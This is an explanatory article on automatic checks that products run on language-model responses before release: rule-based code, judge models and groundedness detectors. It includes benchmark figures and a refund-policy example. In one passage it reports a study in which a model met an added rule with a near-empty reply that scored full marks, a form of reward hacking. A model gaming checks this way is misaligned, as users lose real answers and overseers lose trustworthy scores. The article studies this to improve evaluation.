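# Automated Quality Checks on Language Model Responses Before Release

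## The last check before a response is released

A final check is an automatic test that a product built on a language model runs on each finished response before the user sees it. The usual argument for this check is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so tests before launch cannot guarantee the quality of every later answer. This argument appears in Comet's *Guardrails overview*, part of the manual for a tool that monitors such products. Some checks are a few lines of ordinary code. Others compare the response with source texts, or pass it to a judge, a second language model that returns a score or verdict on its quality. Quality here covers correctness, relevance, completeness and tone. Filters against harmful content and attacks often run at the same point, and vendors sell both kinds of check as "guardrails", but harmful content is a separate subject with its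 own literature.

### A question about headphones

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether they can return headphones they have opened. The shop's policy allows a refund for unopened items within 30 days and store credit for opened ones.

The product first searches the shop's documents for passages relevant to the question, a step known as retrieval, and adds the returns policy to the model's input. The model then writes a fluent, friendly draft containing sympathy about the headphones and a promise of a full refund within 30 days. The product sends the draft to the final check along with the question and the policy.

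Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a check that takes these same three inputs. According to its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the service returns one score for how well the source supports the response and another for how well the response fits the question. The shop sets a minimum for each score. If both minimums are 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores lower on either.

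If the draft passes, the product releases it unchanged. If it fails, the product can repair it, regenerate it or escalate it. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the manual for a software library of such checks, describes a validator that repairs a draft by deleting sentences it estimates to be unsupported. Here that would remove the refund promise and leave a sympathetic reply that doesn't answer the customer. The most drastic repair replaces the whole draft with a fixed message, as the AWS service does. To regenerate, the product asks the model for a new draft, usually with a note on what was wrong with the old one. To escalate, it hands the conversation to a person or a stronger checker. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a system that pauses before sensitive actions such as cancelling an order, saves its state, and continues once someone has approved or rejected the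 action.

A similar mistake has already cost one company money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and ordered it to pay C$812.02, most of it damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Still, a check that compared the reply with the linked page could have caught the error.

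### Blocking a response or reviewing it later

A company can also evaluate responses afterwards, from its logs. hamel.dev's FAQ entry *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* distinguishes this from checking them before release. A guardrail sits between the model and the user and can stop a response. An evaluator runs later, without holding back the response, and its results feed dashboards and regression tests. According to Comet, guardrails run on every request and add to the waiting time, while evaluators can run on a sample and add none. Many companies use both. The weakness of watching live traffic, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, is that problems reach users before the company knows about them; in the headphones example, the customer may have posted the headphones before a reviewer finds the reply.

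Many chat products stream their text, showing words as the model produces them, but a blocking check on the finished response has to hold those words back until it is done. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two options. By default, every check finishes before any text appears. With streaming switched on, text appears immediately while the checks run, so unacceptable text may show briefly. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar pair of modes. In the faster one, the service can block only the chunks that follow the problem it has found, so a refund promise in the first sentence may already have reached the user. Completeness is even harder to check during streaming, because nobody can tell that an answer has left something out until it ends.

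How much delay is tolerable depends on the product. According to hamel.dev, a blocking check typically has a few milliseconds to run, which is enough for ordinary code but too little for most judge models. NVIDIA found that the first layer of its own guardrails added about half a second on average, and later layers very little. Those were safety checks, but the delay is a fair guide for quality checks too. Another hamel.dev entry, *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, concludes that a team would almost never use a slow judge as a blocking check, though it allows for exceptions. Some commercial products now use judges this way. Comet offers a judge as one of its blocking rules, and the "supervisors" in Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* are AI systems that review each customer-service reply as the agent generates it. Half a second seems an acceptable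 delay for a question with the shop's money at stake.

False alarms are the other constraint on blocking checks. When a check wrongly blocks a good answer, the customer loses it or waits for a rewrite, so teams treat these errors as production bugs, according to hamel.dev. A false alarm in an evaluation of old logs only wastes a minute of an employee's time.

Two rates describe how well a check performs. The catch rate is the share of bad responses that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good responses that it flags. Human raters decide which responses are good and which are bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. (They use the vocabulary of medical testing and count "correct" as the positive result, so their "specificity"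 is the catch rate, and one minus their "sensitivity" is the false-alarm rate.) That judge has a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it checks 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are bad, the expected result is:

| | Check releases it | Check flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good draft** | 810 | 90 (false alarms) | 900 |
| **Bad draft** | 30 (misses) | 70 (catches) | 100 |

Suppose a judge catches 70% of bad drafts and wrongly stops 10% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are bad, it stops 160, and 90 of those are fine. The share of false alarms among stopped drafts rises as the underlying model improves. With only 20 bad drafts in the 1,000, the same judge would catch 14 and wrongly stop 98, which is seven false alarms for every catch. Neither rate is informative without the other, since a check that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero but also a catch rate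 of zero.

The same errors do less damage in later evaluation, because a company can correct for them. In the table 84% of drafts pass, although 90% are good. Write *p* for the share that passes, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend then gives the true share of good responses as

(*p* − (1 − *c*)) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.90.

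The company has to estimate *c* and *f* from a set of responses that people have also labelled, and any uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. The formula also corrects only an average. It cannot identify which 30 of the released drafts were bad, whereas a blocking check has to pass or block each draft individually.

### What "quality" covers

A verdict of "bad" can refer to several different faults. The headphones draft has some of them and is free of others.

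| Property | Meaning | The headphones draft |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The response has the required length, layout and fields | Passes |
| Support | The source text backs every claim (also called groundedness) | Fails: the policy gives store credit |
| Truth | The claims match the facts | Fails, if the policy page is up to date |
| Relevance | The response addresses the question | Passes |
| Completeness | The response covers what the user needs to know | Fails: store credit is missing |
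| Clarity | The user can follow it easily | Passes |
| Tone | The manner suits the situation | Passes |
| Usefulness | The user can act on it and be better off | Fails: the refund will not come |

A response can be fully supported by its source and still be false. If the shop changed its policy last week and nobody updated the page, a draft offering store credit on the old terms would match the page but be false. Support is also different from relevance. In an example from AWS, the source text names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. A reply that London is the capital of the UK is fully supported but does not answer the question. Replying that London is the capital of Japan would address the question but contradict the source.

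*OpeNLGauge* (2025), which presents a method for evaluating generated text, describes faithfulness as precision, meaning that the source data must support everything in the text. Coverage measures how much of the data the text includes. A reply that mentioned only the 30-day rule for unopened items would be entirely faithful but would leave out the one clause this customer needed.

Writing quality is separate from all of this. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs the model that judges fluency not to penalise false or unsupported claims, and not to mark a response down for missing the question unless the text itself becomes hard to read. The headphones draft would score very well under those instructions, so a product that checked only for fluent, friendly replies would send it.

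In practice, the boundaries between criteria are not always this clear. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a study of response quality in 47 language varieties, scores fluency and tone separately but groups factuality, completeness and grounding in local context under one heading. Anthropic's sample rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring) for a refund conversation separates more of them, with three assertions that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based the response on the retrieved policy. The headphones draft would meet the first two and fail the third, so the shop would know what to fix.

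### Scoring one response, two responses, or against a reference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of judge models, distinguishes three ways of using them. In single-response scoring, or pointwise scoring, the judge scores one response to a question. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same question or declares a tie. In reference-guided scoring, it also gets a reference answer, a known good solution, to compare with the response.

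*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical single-response prompt, in which one score from 1 to 10 covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The headphones draft, which is clear but wrong, might get the same 6 as a draft that is correct but muddled.

A judge model is more accurate when it has a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 with a reference solution. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models no longer share its trouble with simple maths, but references still helped in later work. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a reference answer raised the average accuracy of single-response scoring from 67.8% to 73.6% across eleven open models.

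A final check can often compare the response with the source text. For example, a shop's returns policy may not answer a customer's question word for word, but it determines what a correct answer must contain. The check usually has no reference answer, because a shop that already had the right answer would send it. It also has no second response for comparison, because the product has written only one draft. The product could write another, but that would take more time, and both drafts might contain the same mistake.

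Much of the published evidence on judges comes from pairwise comparison. In the best-known result from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests judges against ratings of single responses, but it also uses ten collections of preference pairs. Even when a judge scores responses one at a time, researchers often compare the scores in pairs and count how often the preferred response scored higher. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* computes accuracy this way, as does *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) on its preference data.

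Converting a judge's scores into pairwise rankings discards whether each score clears the pass mark, which a final check depends on. Suppose a judge gives a correct reply about headphones 9 out of 10 and an incorrect promise of a refund 8. If it scored every pair this way, its pairwise accuracy would be 100%, but with a pass mark of 7 it would release every bad reply, and its catch rate would be zero. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) likewise assigns pairwise methods to collecting preferences and single-response scoring to work that needs "calibrated absolute judgments", such as grading.

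Whitehouse and colleagues measured how much a model's grading suffers when it sees only one response at a time. They had eight models grade responses from 1 to 5 under a detailed rubric, either one at a time or with two responses to the same prompt side by side. The models graded each response in both conditions, so the main difference was whether they could see a second response. GPT-4.1's grades put the two responses in the same order as the human grades (ties included) for 59% of pairs when it saw both, and for 42% when it saw them separately. Every model also scored 6 to 12 points higher with both responses in view on macro-F1, a measure of how accurately a judge assigns each of the five grades. Adding three graded examples to the prompt closed only part of that gap. Rubrics helped single-response grading most, adding about 4 points on average, compared with about 1 for pairs. The models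 date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

The headphones check, however, has a source text to consult, which their judges lacked. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested judges on Romanian answers from a retrieval system. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human judgments 86% of the time when it scored each answer by itself for faithfulness to the retrieved text, and 90% of the time when it chose the more relevant of two answers. Because the two figures concern different properties, comparing them doesn't reveal how much the second answer helped. The 86% figure does suggest that a judge can work without a second answer when it has a text to check the response against.

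## Properties that ordinary code can verify

A short program can find some faults in a response without a judge, for example by counting words, looking up a price or testing a link. These checks are deterministic, meaning they always give the same verdict on the same inputs. Most finish within the few milliseconds available to a blocking check, though loading a web page or running a program takes longer.

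| Check | What goes in | What the code computes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The response and a schema, which lists the required fields and their types | Whether the response parses and has every field in the right type | Whether the values are right |
| Length | The response and a limit | The number of words, sentences or characters | Whether the words answer the question |
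| Phrases | The response and a list of required or forbidden phrases | Whether each phrase occurs | What the sentence around the phrase means |
| Language | The response and the expected language | The most probable language, from patterns of letters and words | Whether the text is accurate or reads naturally |
| Links | Every web address in the response | Whether the page loads | Whether the page supports the claim |
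| Figures | Numbers in the response and a database record | Whether they match, exactly or within a tolerance | Whether this was the right record |
| Arithmetic | The numbers and the operation in the response | The result, calculated afresh | Whether these were the right numbers to combine |
| Code | A program in the response and a set of tests | Whether the program gives the expected outputs | What it does with inputs the tests omit |

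The Air Canada reply would probably have passed a link check, even though the page it linked to contradicted it.

### How often models break simple rules

Researchers use the same kinds of rules to test language models, and the scores give a rough idea of how many drafts a rule would stop. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt includes at least one instruction that a simple program can check, drawn from 25 types such as a word limit, a forbidden word, a reply language or a ban on commas. GPT-4, then the leading model, followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

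IFEval no longer separates good models from weak ones. Even a model with only 4 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scores 89.8%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, IFBench, with 58 new types of rule, such as writing two declarative sentences for every question. The same Qwen model scores 59.2% on IFBench, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50%. The paper attributes these low scores to overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's 25 rules rather than the general skill of following instructions.

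Scores have since risen, and Grok 4.3 has the highest on Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%. But Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that three recent Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Ai2's article suggests that laboratories put more training effort into coding and tool use, which does little to improve instruction following.

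A draft usually has to satisfy several product rules at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types. With eight rules, the models satisfied any given rule about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Breaking one rule made a model barely more likely to break another, so the chances roughly multiply. A model that kept each of eight rules 80% of the time would keep all eight in about 17% of drafts. GPT-5.5 did best, satisfying every rule in 64.2% of prompts overall, but in fewer than half of prompts once they had seven rules. Some of the tested rules are deliberately awkward, such as avoiding a given letter, and a business's rules would be easier to follow.

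### Counting words and asking again

Length is among the easiest properties to check, and models often miss a target length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) needed summaries of equal length because judge models tend to favour longer ones. They had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles, each to a tenth of its length, and accepted a summary if its word count was within 10% of that target.

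| Model | First drafts within range | Median first draft, as a share of the target | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% | 4.43 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% | 2.80 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% | 5.11 |

The first column overstates how often the models failed to follow the length instruction. The prompt set only a maximum word count, so a very short draft could follow the instruction and still fall below the range. Most of the misses were short drafts like this.

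To correct summaries of the wrong length, a program counts the words and sends the model a message with the count, the target and the difference. The message includes a request for a shorter version or an invitation to write a longer one, but doesn't specify which content to cut or add. After five failed drafts, the program starts a new conversation with a lower stated limit, and after 100 it keeps the draft closest to the target. Only 4 of the 800 summaries reached 100 drafts, and all four were within 17% of the target.

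Counting and rewriting in a loop works, but a live product could not wait for 100 drafts. Even GLM-4.5-Air's average of about five rounds would be slow in a chat window. Averages can also hide a few very slow cases. Qwen3-235B wrote much better first drafts than Kimi-K2 but needed more rounds, because some of its summaries took very many attempts. Since the loop checks only length, a rewrite could also lose or distort a fact and still pass.

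Retrying helps less when there are many rules. In Vasileva's tests, letting a model correct its own draft or giving it five attempts raised the number of rules it could handle by only one or two.

### Good responses that fail

Code has to find the relevant piece of text before it can apply a rule, and many false alarms arise at this step. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, a naive check fails the email because the formatting marks break the match. To compute a "loose" score, they test each rule again with the bold marks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and accept the response if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score from 76.9% to 79.3%. It also lets some bad responses through, because a reply over the word limit may pass once the code has removed its first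 line.

Checkers for mathematical answers can reject many correct answers because of how they are written. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took correct answers, rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, and ran them through four widely used checkers. The most tolerant accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. For one checker, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. *TinyV* (2025) records a similar rejection, in which the expected answer was "f(x) = 2 x" and the model had written "f(x)=2x".

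*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) covers 58 studies of automatic checkers and finds that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one test, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

Structure checks can also reject usable replies. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) reports a small pilot test in which models had to reply with an object in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. Only 22 of 30 replies parsed as they stood. Seven others contained valid JSON with explanatory text around it, and the answer in the last one was still legible. A strict parser would therefore have rejected eight usable replies. A product can avoid most of these rejections by extracting the JSON before checking it.

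A team could also ask a language model to write the checks, but the resulting code can reject correct responses or accept wrong ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to change a person's location without changing their name or email. The checker written by GPT-5.6 Sol failed to parse the profile as structured data and rejected all six correct cases. Claude Opus 4.8's checker accepted all six, but it also accepted 12 of 18 wrong cases because it did not properly check the name and email. This is a single task, but it is a good reason to test any new rule on known good and bad responses before using it to block anything.

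False alarms also add up across rules. If ten rules each wrongly stop 2% of good drafts, and do so independently, together they stop about 18%.

### Bad responses that pass

Loosening a rule to avoid false alarms can let real errors through. One of Xin's four checkers allowed numbers to differ by 0.01%, to absorb rounding. It therefore accepted 10,001 where the right answer was 10,000, along with every other off-by-one error it judged in numbers that large or larger. A fixed tolerance is safer for money, because 0.01% is half a cent on a $50 pair of headphones but a dollar on a $10,000 order.

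A schema constrains the form of a value but usually does little to ensure that the value is true. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on filling in JSON forms from a text supplied with the question. GPT-5.4 produced a valid form 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference answers. In one valid form, a model entered "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". Exact matching somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it also counts "United States" as an error where the reference answer is "American".

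Tests for code can miss bugs that appear only on inputs their writers didn't think of. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, to 80 times their original number, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Extended tests can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually wrong.

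A response can satisfy the rules in a request while barely answering it. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it normally handled well and added a rule that the response contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and received full marks from the IFBench checker. Three judge models gave that reply an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the added rule.

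Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that satisfied more rules tended to give worse answers. Training small models on such rules raised the share of prompts in which they followed every rule from 27% to 45%, averaged across five setups, but lowered average answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. High rankings on the IFBench leaderboard may therefore come partly at the expense of answer quality. A product that regenerates drafts until they pass its rules could likewise select for replies that follow the rules but answer poorly.

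In the benchmark *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a document from an outline with separate rules for each section. Code checks properties such as how often a word appears, and a judge model checks whether the section covers the required content. A neatly formatted document with nothing in it scores close to zero. Kimi K3 averages 0.90 out of 1, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.84, GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.80 and Claude Fable 5 at 0.76. The judge also makes errors. Compared with human annotations, it reached an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 0.73 out of 1.

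Suppose the shop in the headphones example requires a JSON object with a reply and a link, fewer than 120 words, English text, a working link to the returns page and no mention of competitors. The draft meets these requirements, and its "30 days" matches the return period in the shop's database. If it named an amount, code could also confirm that $79 for the headphones plus $5 for postage makes $84. The draft passes these checks even though the customer won't get the refund.

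A rule forbidding the phrase "full refund" would catch this draft, but it would also block the correct reply "We can't offer a full refund on opened headphones" and miss "you'll get all your money back". A rule requiring the words "store credit" for opened items would be better if the order record showed that the box was open, but that fact appears only in the customer's message. To catch the mistake reliably, the check has to compare what the reply means with what the policy allows.

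## Whether the response is supported by its sources

A groundedness check compares the claims in a response with the text the product gave the model. Models can make unsupported claims even when the prompt contains the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard that measures hallucinations, meaning content the source does not support, in models' summaries of a supplied text. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models do not always hallucinate less.

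### Checking one claim at a time

The check splits the response into claims and finds the source passage relevant to each one. It then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and combines these verdicts into one for the whole response.

Suppose the headphones draft reads, "I'm so sorry the headphones didn't suit you! You can send them back within 30 days for a full refund." The first sentence contains no claim about the policy, so the check can skip it and test only the three claims in the second.

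| Claim | Relevant part of the policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the opened headphones | Store credit for opened items | Supported, by a short inference |
| The customer has 30 days to return them | 30 days for unopened items, no deadline given for opened ones | Silent |
| The customer will get a full refund | Store credit for opened items | Contradicted |

The customer mentioned in the question that the headphones are open, but the draft doesn't include this. Splitting the draft into claims carelessly would produce "you can get a full refund within 30 days", which a checker could match to the clause on unopened items and accept. Each claim therefore has to include enough context to make sense alone.

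When the verdicts on individual sentences differ, the whole answer usually gets the worst one. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule in its benchmark, TRIVIA+, where an answer is unfaithful if it contains even one sentence that the source contradicts or does not mention.

It is less clear how finely to split a response into claims. If the pieces are too large, a claim can pass when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that this error recurs with multi-part statements. If the pieces are too small, they lose their context, as *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns. For example, "You'll get a refund if the box is still sealed" might become "you'll get a refund", which leaves out the condition.

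The benefit of splitting a response into small claims also depends on finding the right evidence for each one. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the evidence for 1,169 small claims taken from 399 rumours on Twitter. A model judged the rumours more accurately when each small claim came with its own evidence. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every small claim, splitting brought no gain and often made the results worse. The main test also gave the model human verdicts on the small claims, so the gain is likely to be smaller in a real check.

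### Similar wording is not support

Text similarity is the way to compare a response with its source that takes the least computation. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things, and a program computes how close two lists are. The headphones draft shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with the policy, including "refund" and "30 days". A correct reply offering store credit would also share them. Both would probably score high, because the draft is wrong about which items the refund covers, and that barely changes the topic.

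An entailment model is built to estimate the probability that a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Many such models are small enough to run quickly. A large judge model costs more to run, but it can take the question, the policy and the draft together, and so connect the customer's remark about the open box with the policy's clause on opened items.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared these tools on HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. Sinha set thresholds for the similarity and entailment methods so that they caught about 95% of the hallucinated answers, and used the judge's verdicts directly.

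| Method | Hallucinated answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 95% | 100% |
| One general entailment model | 94% | 100% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67% | 7% |

The judge caught fewer hallucinations, so the rows are not directly comparable. But even with the threshold relaxed to catch only 67% of hallucinations, embeddings would still have flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. Similarity did work on a different test, in which Sinha paired each document with the answer to another question. A combination of embedding and entailment scores caught 96% of those wrong answers with no false alarms. This makes a reply on the wrong topic easy to detect, but it doesn't help with the headphones draft, which is on the right topic.

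A weakness of HaluEval is that its wrong answers come from a model instructed to write them. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained on such examples could detect them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.996, but the same kind of training gave only 0.66 to 0.67 on two benchmarks of naturally occurring errors. Sinha's evidence against similarity also includes a test on 300 responses in which any errors occurred naturally, where the combined score still flagged 88% of the faithful responses.

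Entailment models do much better when developers train them to check whether sources support a response. MiniCheck-7B learned from synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *HalluGuard* (2025) reproduces results from a public leaderboard on which MiniCheck-7B scored 77.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024, scored 77.2%.

### How accurate current detectors are

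The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks detectors on eleven combined datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The test set has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a detector catches and the share of supported claims it accepts. A detector that accepts every claim therefore scores 50%.

In November 2026, the five best published systems averaged between 78.5% and 79.5%. A commercial checker from Hobbs and Hinson, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%. The best systems are only about two points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faulty labels may partly explain this plateau. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined suspect items in fact-checking benchmarks and found 117 with wrong labels, 159 that were ambiguous, and only 68 that were real model errors.

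Detectors with nearly the same average can make quite different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson ran some of their component models alone on 2,992 of the claims. These included a fast "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, and a general-purpose frontier model.

| Detector | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decision model | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
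| Frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| Three models combined | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a similar difference on 495 claims. Jev, a commercial decision model, and GPT-6 Astra were within a point of each other in balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. Jev cost about five cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. A shop that compared only balanced accuracy and price might choose Jev without noticing that it would release more unsupported claims.

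These rates apply to single claims, and a response usually contains several. On the RAGTruth claims, which make up more than half of LLM-AggreFact, Hobbs and Hinson's fast model wrongly flagged 7.3% of supported claims. If errors were independent, it would stop 32% of responses that make five claims, all supported. Their combined system caught 91% of unsupported claims, compared with the fast model's 79%, but it wrongly flagged 15.1% of supported ones and would stop 56% of the same five-claim responses. Errors within one response are probably not independent, which would lower both figures, but a team should still measure false alarms on whole responses before it lets a detector block them.

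RAGTruth also has labels for whole responses. It covers question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data, all written by models from around 2023. In the question-answering part, the share of responses containing hallucinations ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) flagged 916 of the 2,700 test responses, and 740 of those 916 (81%) did contain hallucinations.

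That detector was the best of five training runs, and its test data contained many bad responses. In a product with few bad drafts, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. However, some of the 176 may have been correct catches. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many hallucinated passages unmarked.

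Responses are harder to check against long sources. The TRIVIA+ dataset includes documents of up to 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Its F1 score fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, while a small trained detector's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Even trained human annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time, so each answer in TRIVIA+ has labels from several of them. Newer judges may do better on long sources, but Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 systems also lost accuracy on long documents.

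The benchmark FaithBench consists of summaries on which detectors tended to disagree. *FaithBench* (2024) tested twelve detectors and found balanced accuracies between 44.9% and 57.7%, close to chance. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reached 84.0% with the model o3-mini-high and a prompting method called FaithJudge. Much of the improvement came from the method, since GPT-4o rose from 56.3% with a plain prompt to 79.5% with FaithJudge.

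A detector's error rates also vary with the model that wrote the text. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic detectors' estimates of overall accuracy are off by different amounts for different systems. If the shop changes the model behind its assistant, it should measure the catch rate and false-alarm rate again.

### Invention, distortion and inference

RAGTruth's annotators classified errors by whether they conflict with the source or have no basis in it, and by whether they are evident or subtle. If the shop's assistant offered a free courier that the policy doesn't mention, that would be an evident error with no basis in the source. The refund promise is a subtler conflict, because it applies a real rule to the wrong items. AWS gives a similar banking example, in which the source lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the response presents it as the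 card's transaction charge.

These distortions are hard to catch in otherwise accurate text. One LLM-AggreFact dataset pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences, and only 57 of its 558 summaries are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's fast model caught 21 of the 57, and their combined system caught 33. The errors that only the combined system caught were mostly small, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time or quantity. The combined system correctly classified 15 summaries that the fast model got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time.

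Made-up facts seem easier to detect, at least with crude methods. Sinha's similarity scores wrongly flagged half of the faithful texts in a set of GPT-3 biographies, compared with 100% on HaluEval. Most of the sampled errors in the biographies were made-up facts, such as awards. The figure for the biographies is very rough because only about 19 of the 238 were faithful.

A third difficulty is that a claim can follow from the source without being stated in it. If a customer bought unopened headphones on 15 May, the assistant could reasonably reply that the refund period ends on 14 June, even though the policy does not contain that date. A response can also add harmless general knowledge. FaithBench's annotators labelled such additions "benign" if they were true but absent from the article, and used "unwanted" for contradictions and unsupported content.

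Strict detectors reject many of these acceptable claims. On a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, Hobbs and Hinson's combined system accepted only 71% of the supported ones, against 88% for the fast model alone. A sample of the combined system's errors included fair paraphrases and claims with one trivial detail missing from the source. The system also has a rule that compares numbers in the claim with those in the source. Code can do this reliably, but a mismatch doesn't always mean that the claim is wrong. Across the whole benchmark, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

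### Two commercial checks

AWS lets the customer choose how strict to be about inference. The default "Classic" version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The "Standard" version allows both. A shop that wants a friendly assistant could therefore get false alarms if it keeps the default.

The customer can set the minimum scores for support and relevance from 0 to 0.99. AWS suggests 0.7 for both as a starting point for conversation and reasoning in the Standard version. The same response can score differently in the two versions, so AWS advises retesting the thresholds after switching. The source can have up to 100,000 characters and the response up to 5,000.

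Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service with two modes. The fast mode, for live products, returns "grounded" or "ungrounded" with no explanation. The slower mode, which Microsoft recommends for development and debugging, explains which passages are unsupported and why. An optional feature rewrites unsupported text to match the source. The manual describes no adjustable threshold. Microsoft has optimised the service for English.

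Neither company's manual gives a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The shop would have to run the check on its own labelled drafts to learn what a score of 0.7 means for them.

### When there is no source text

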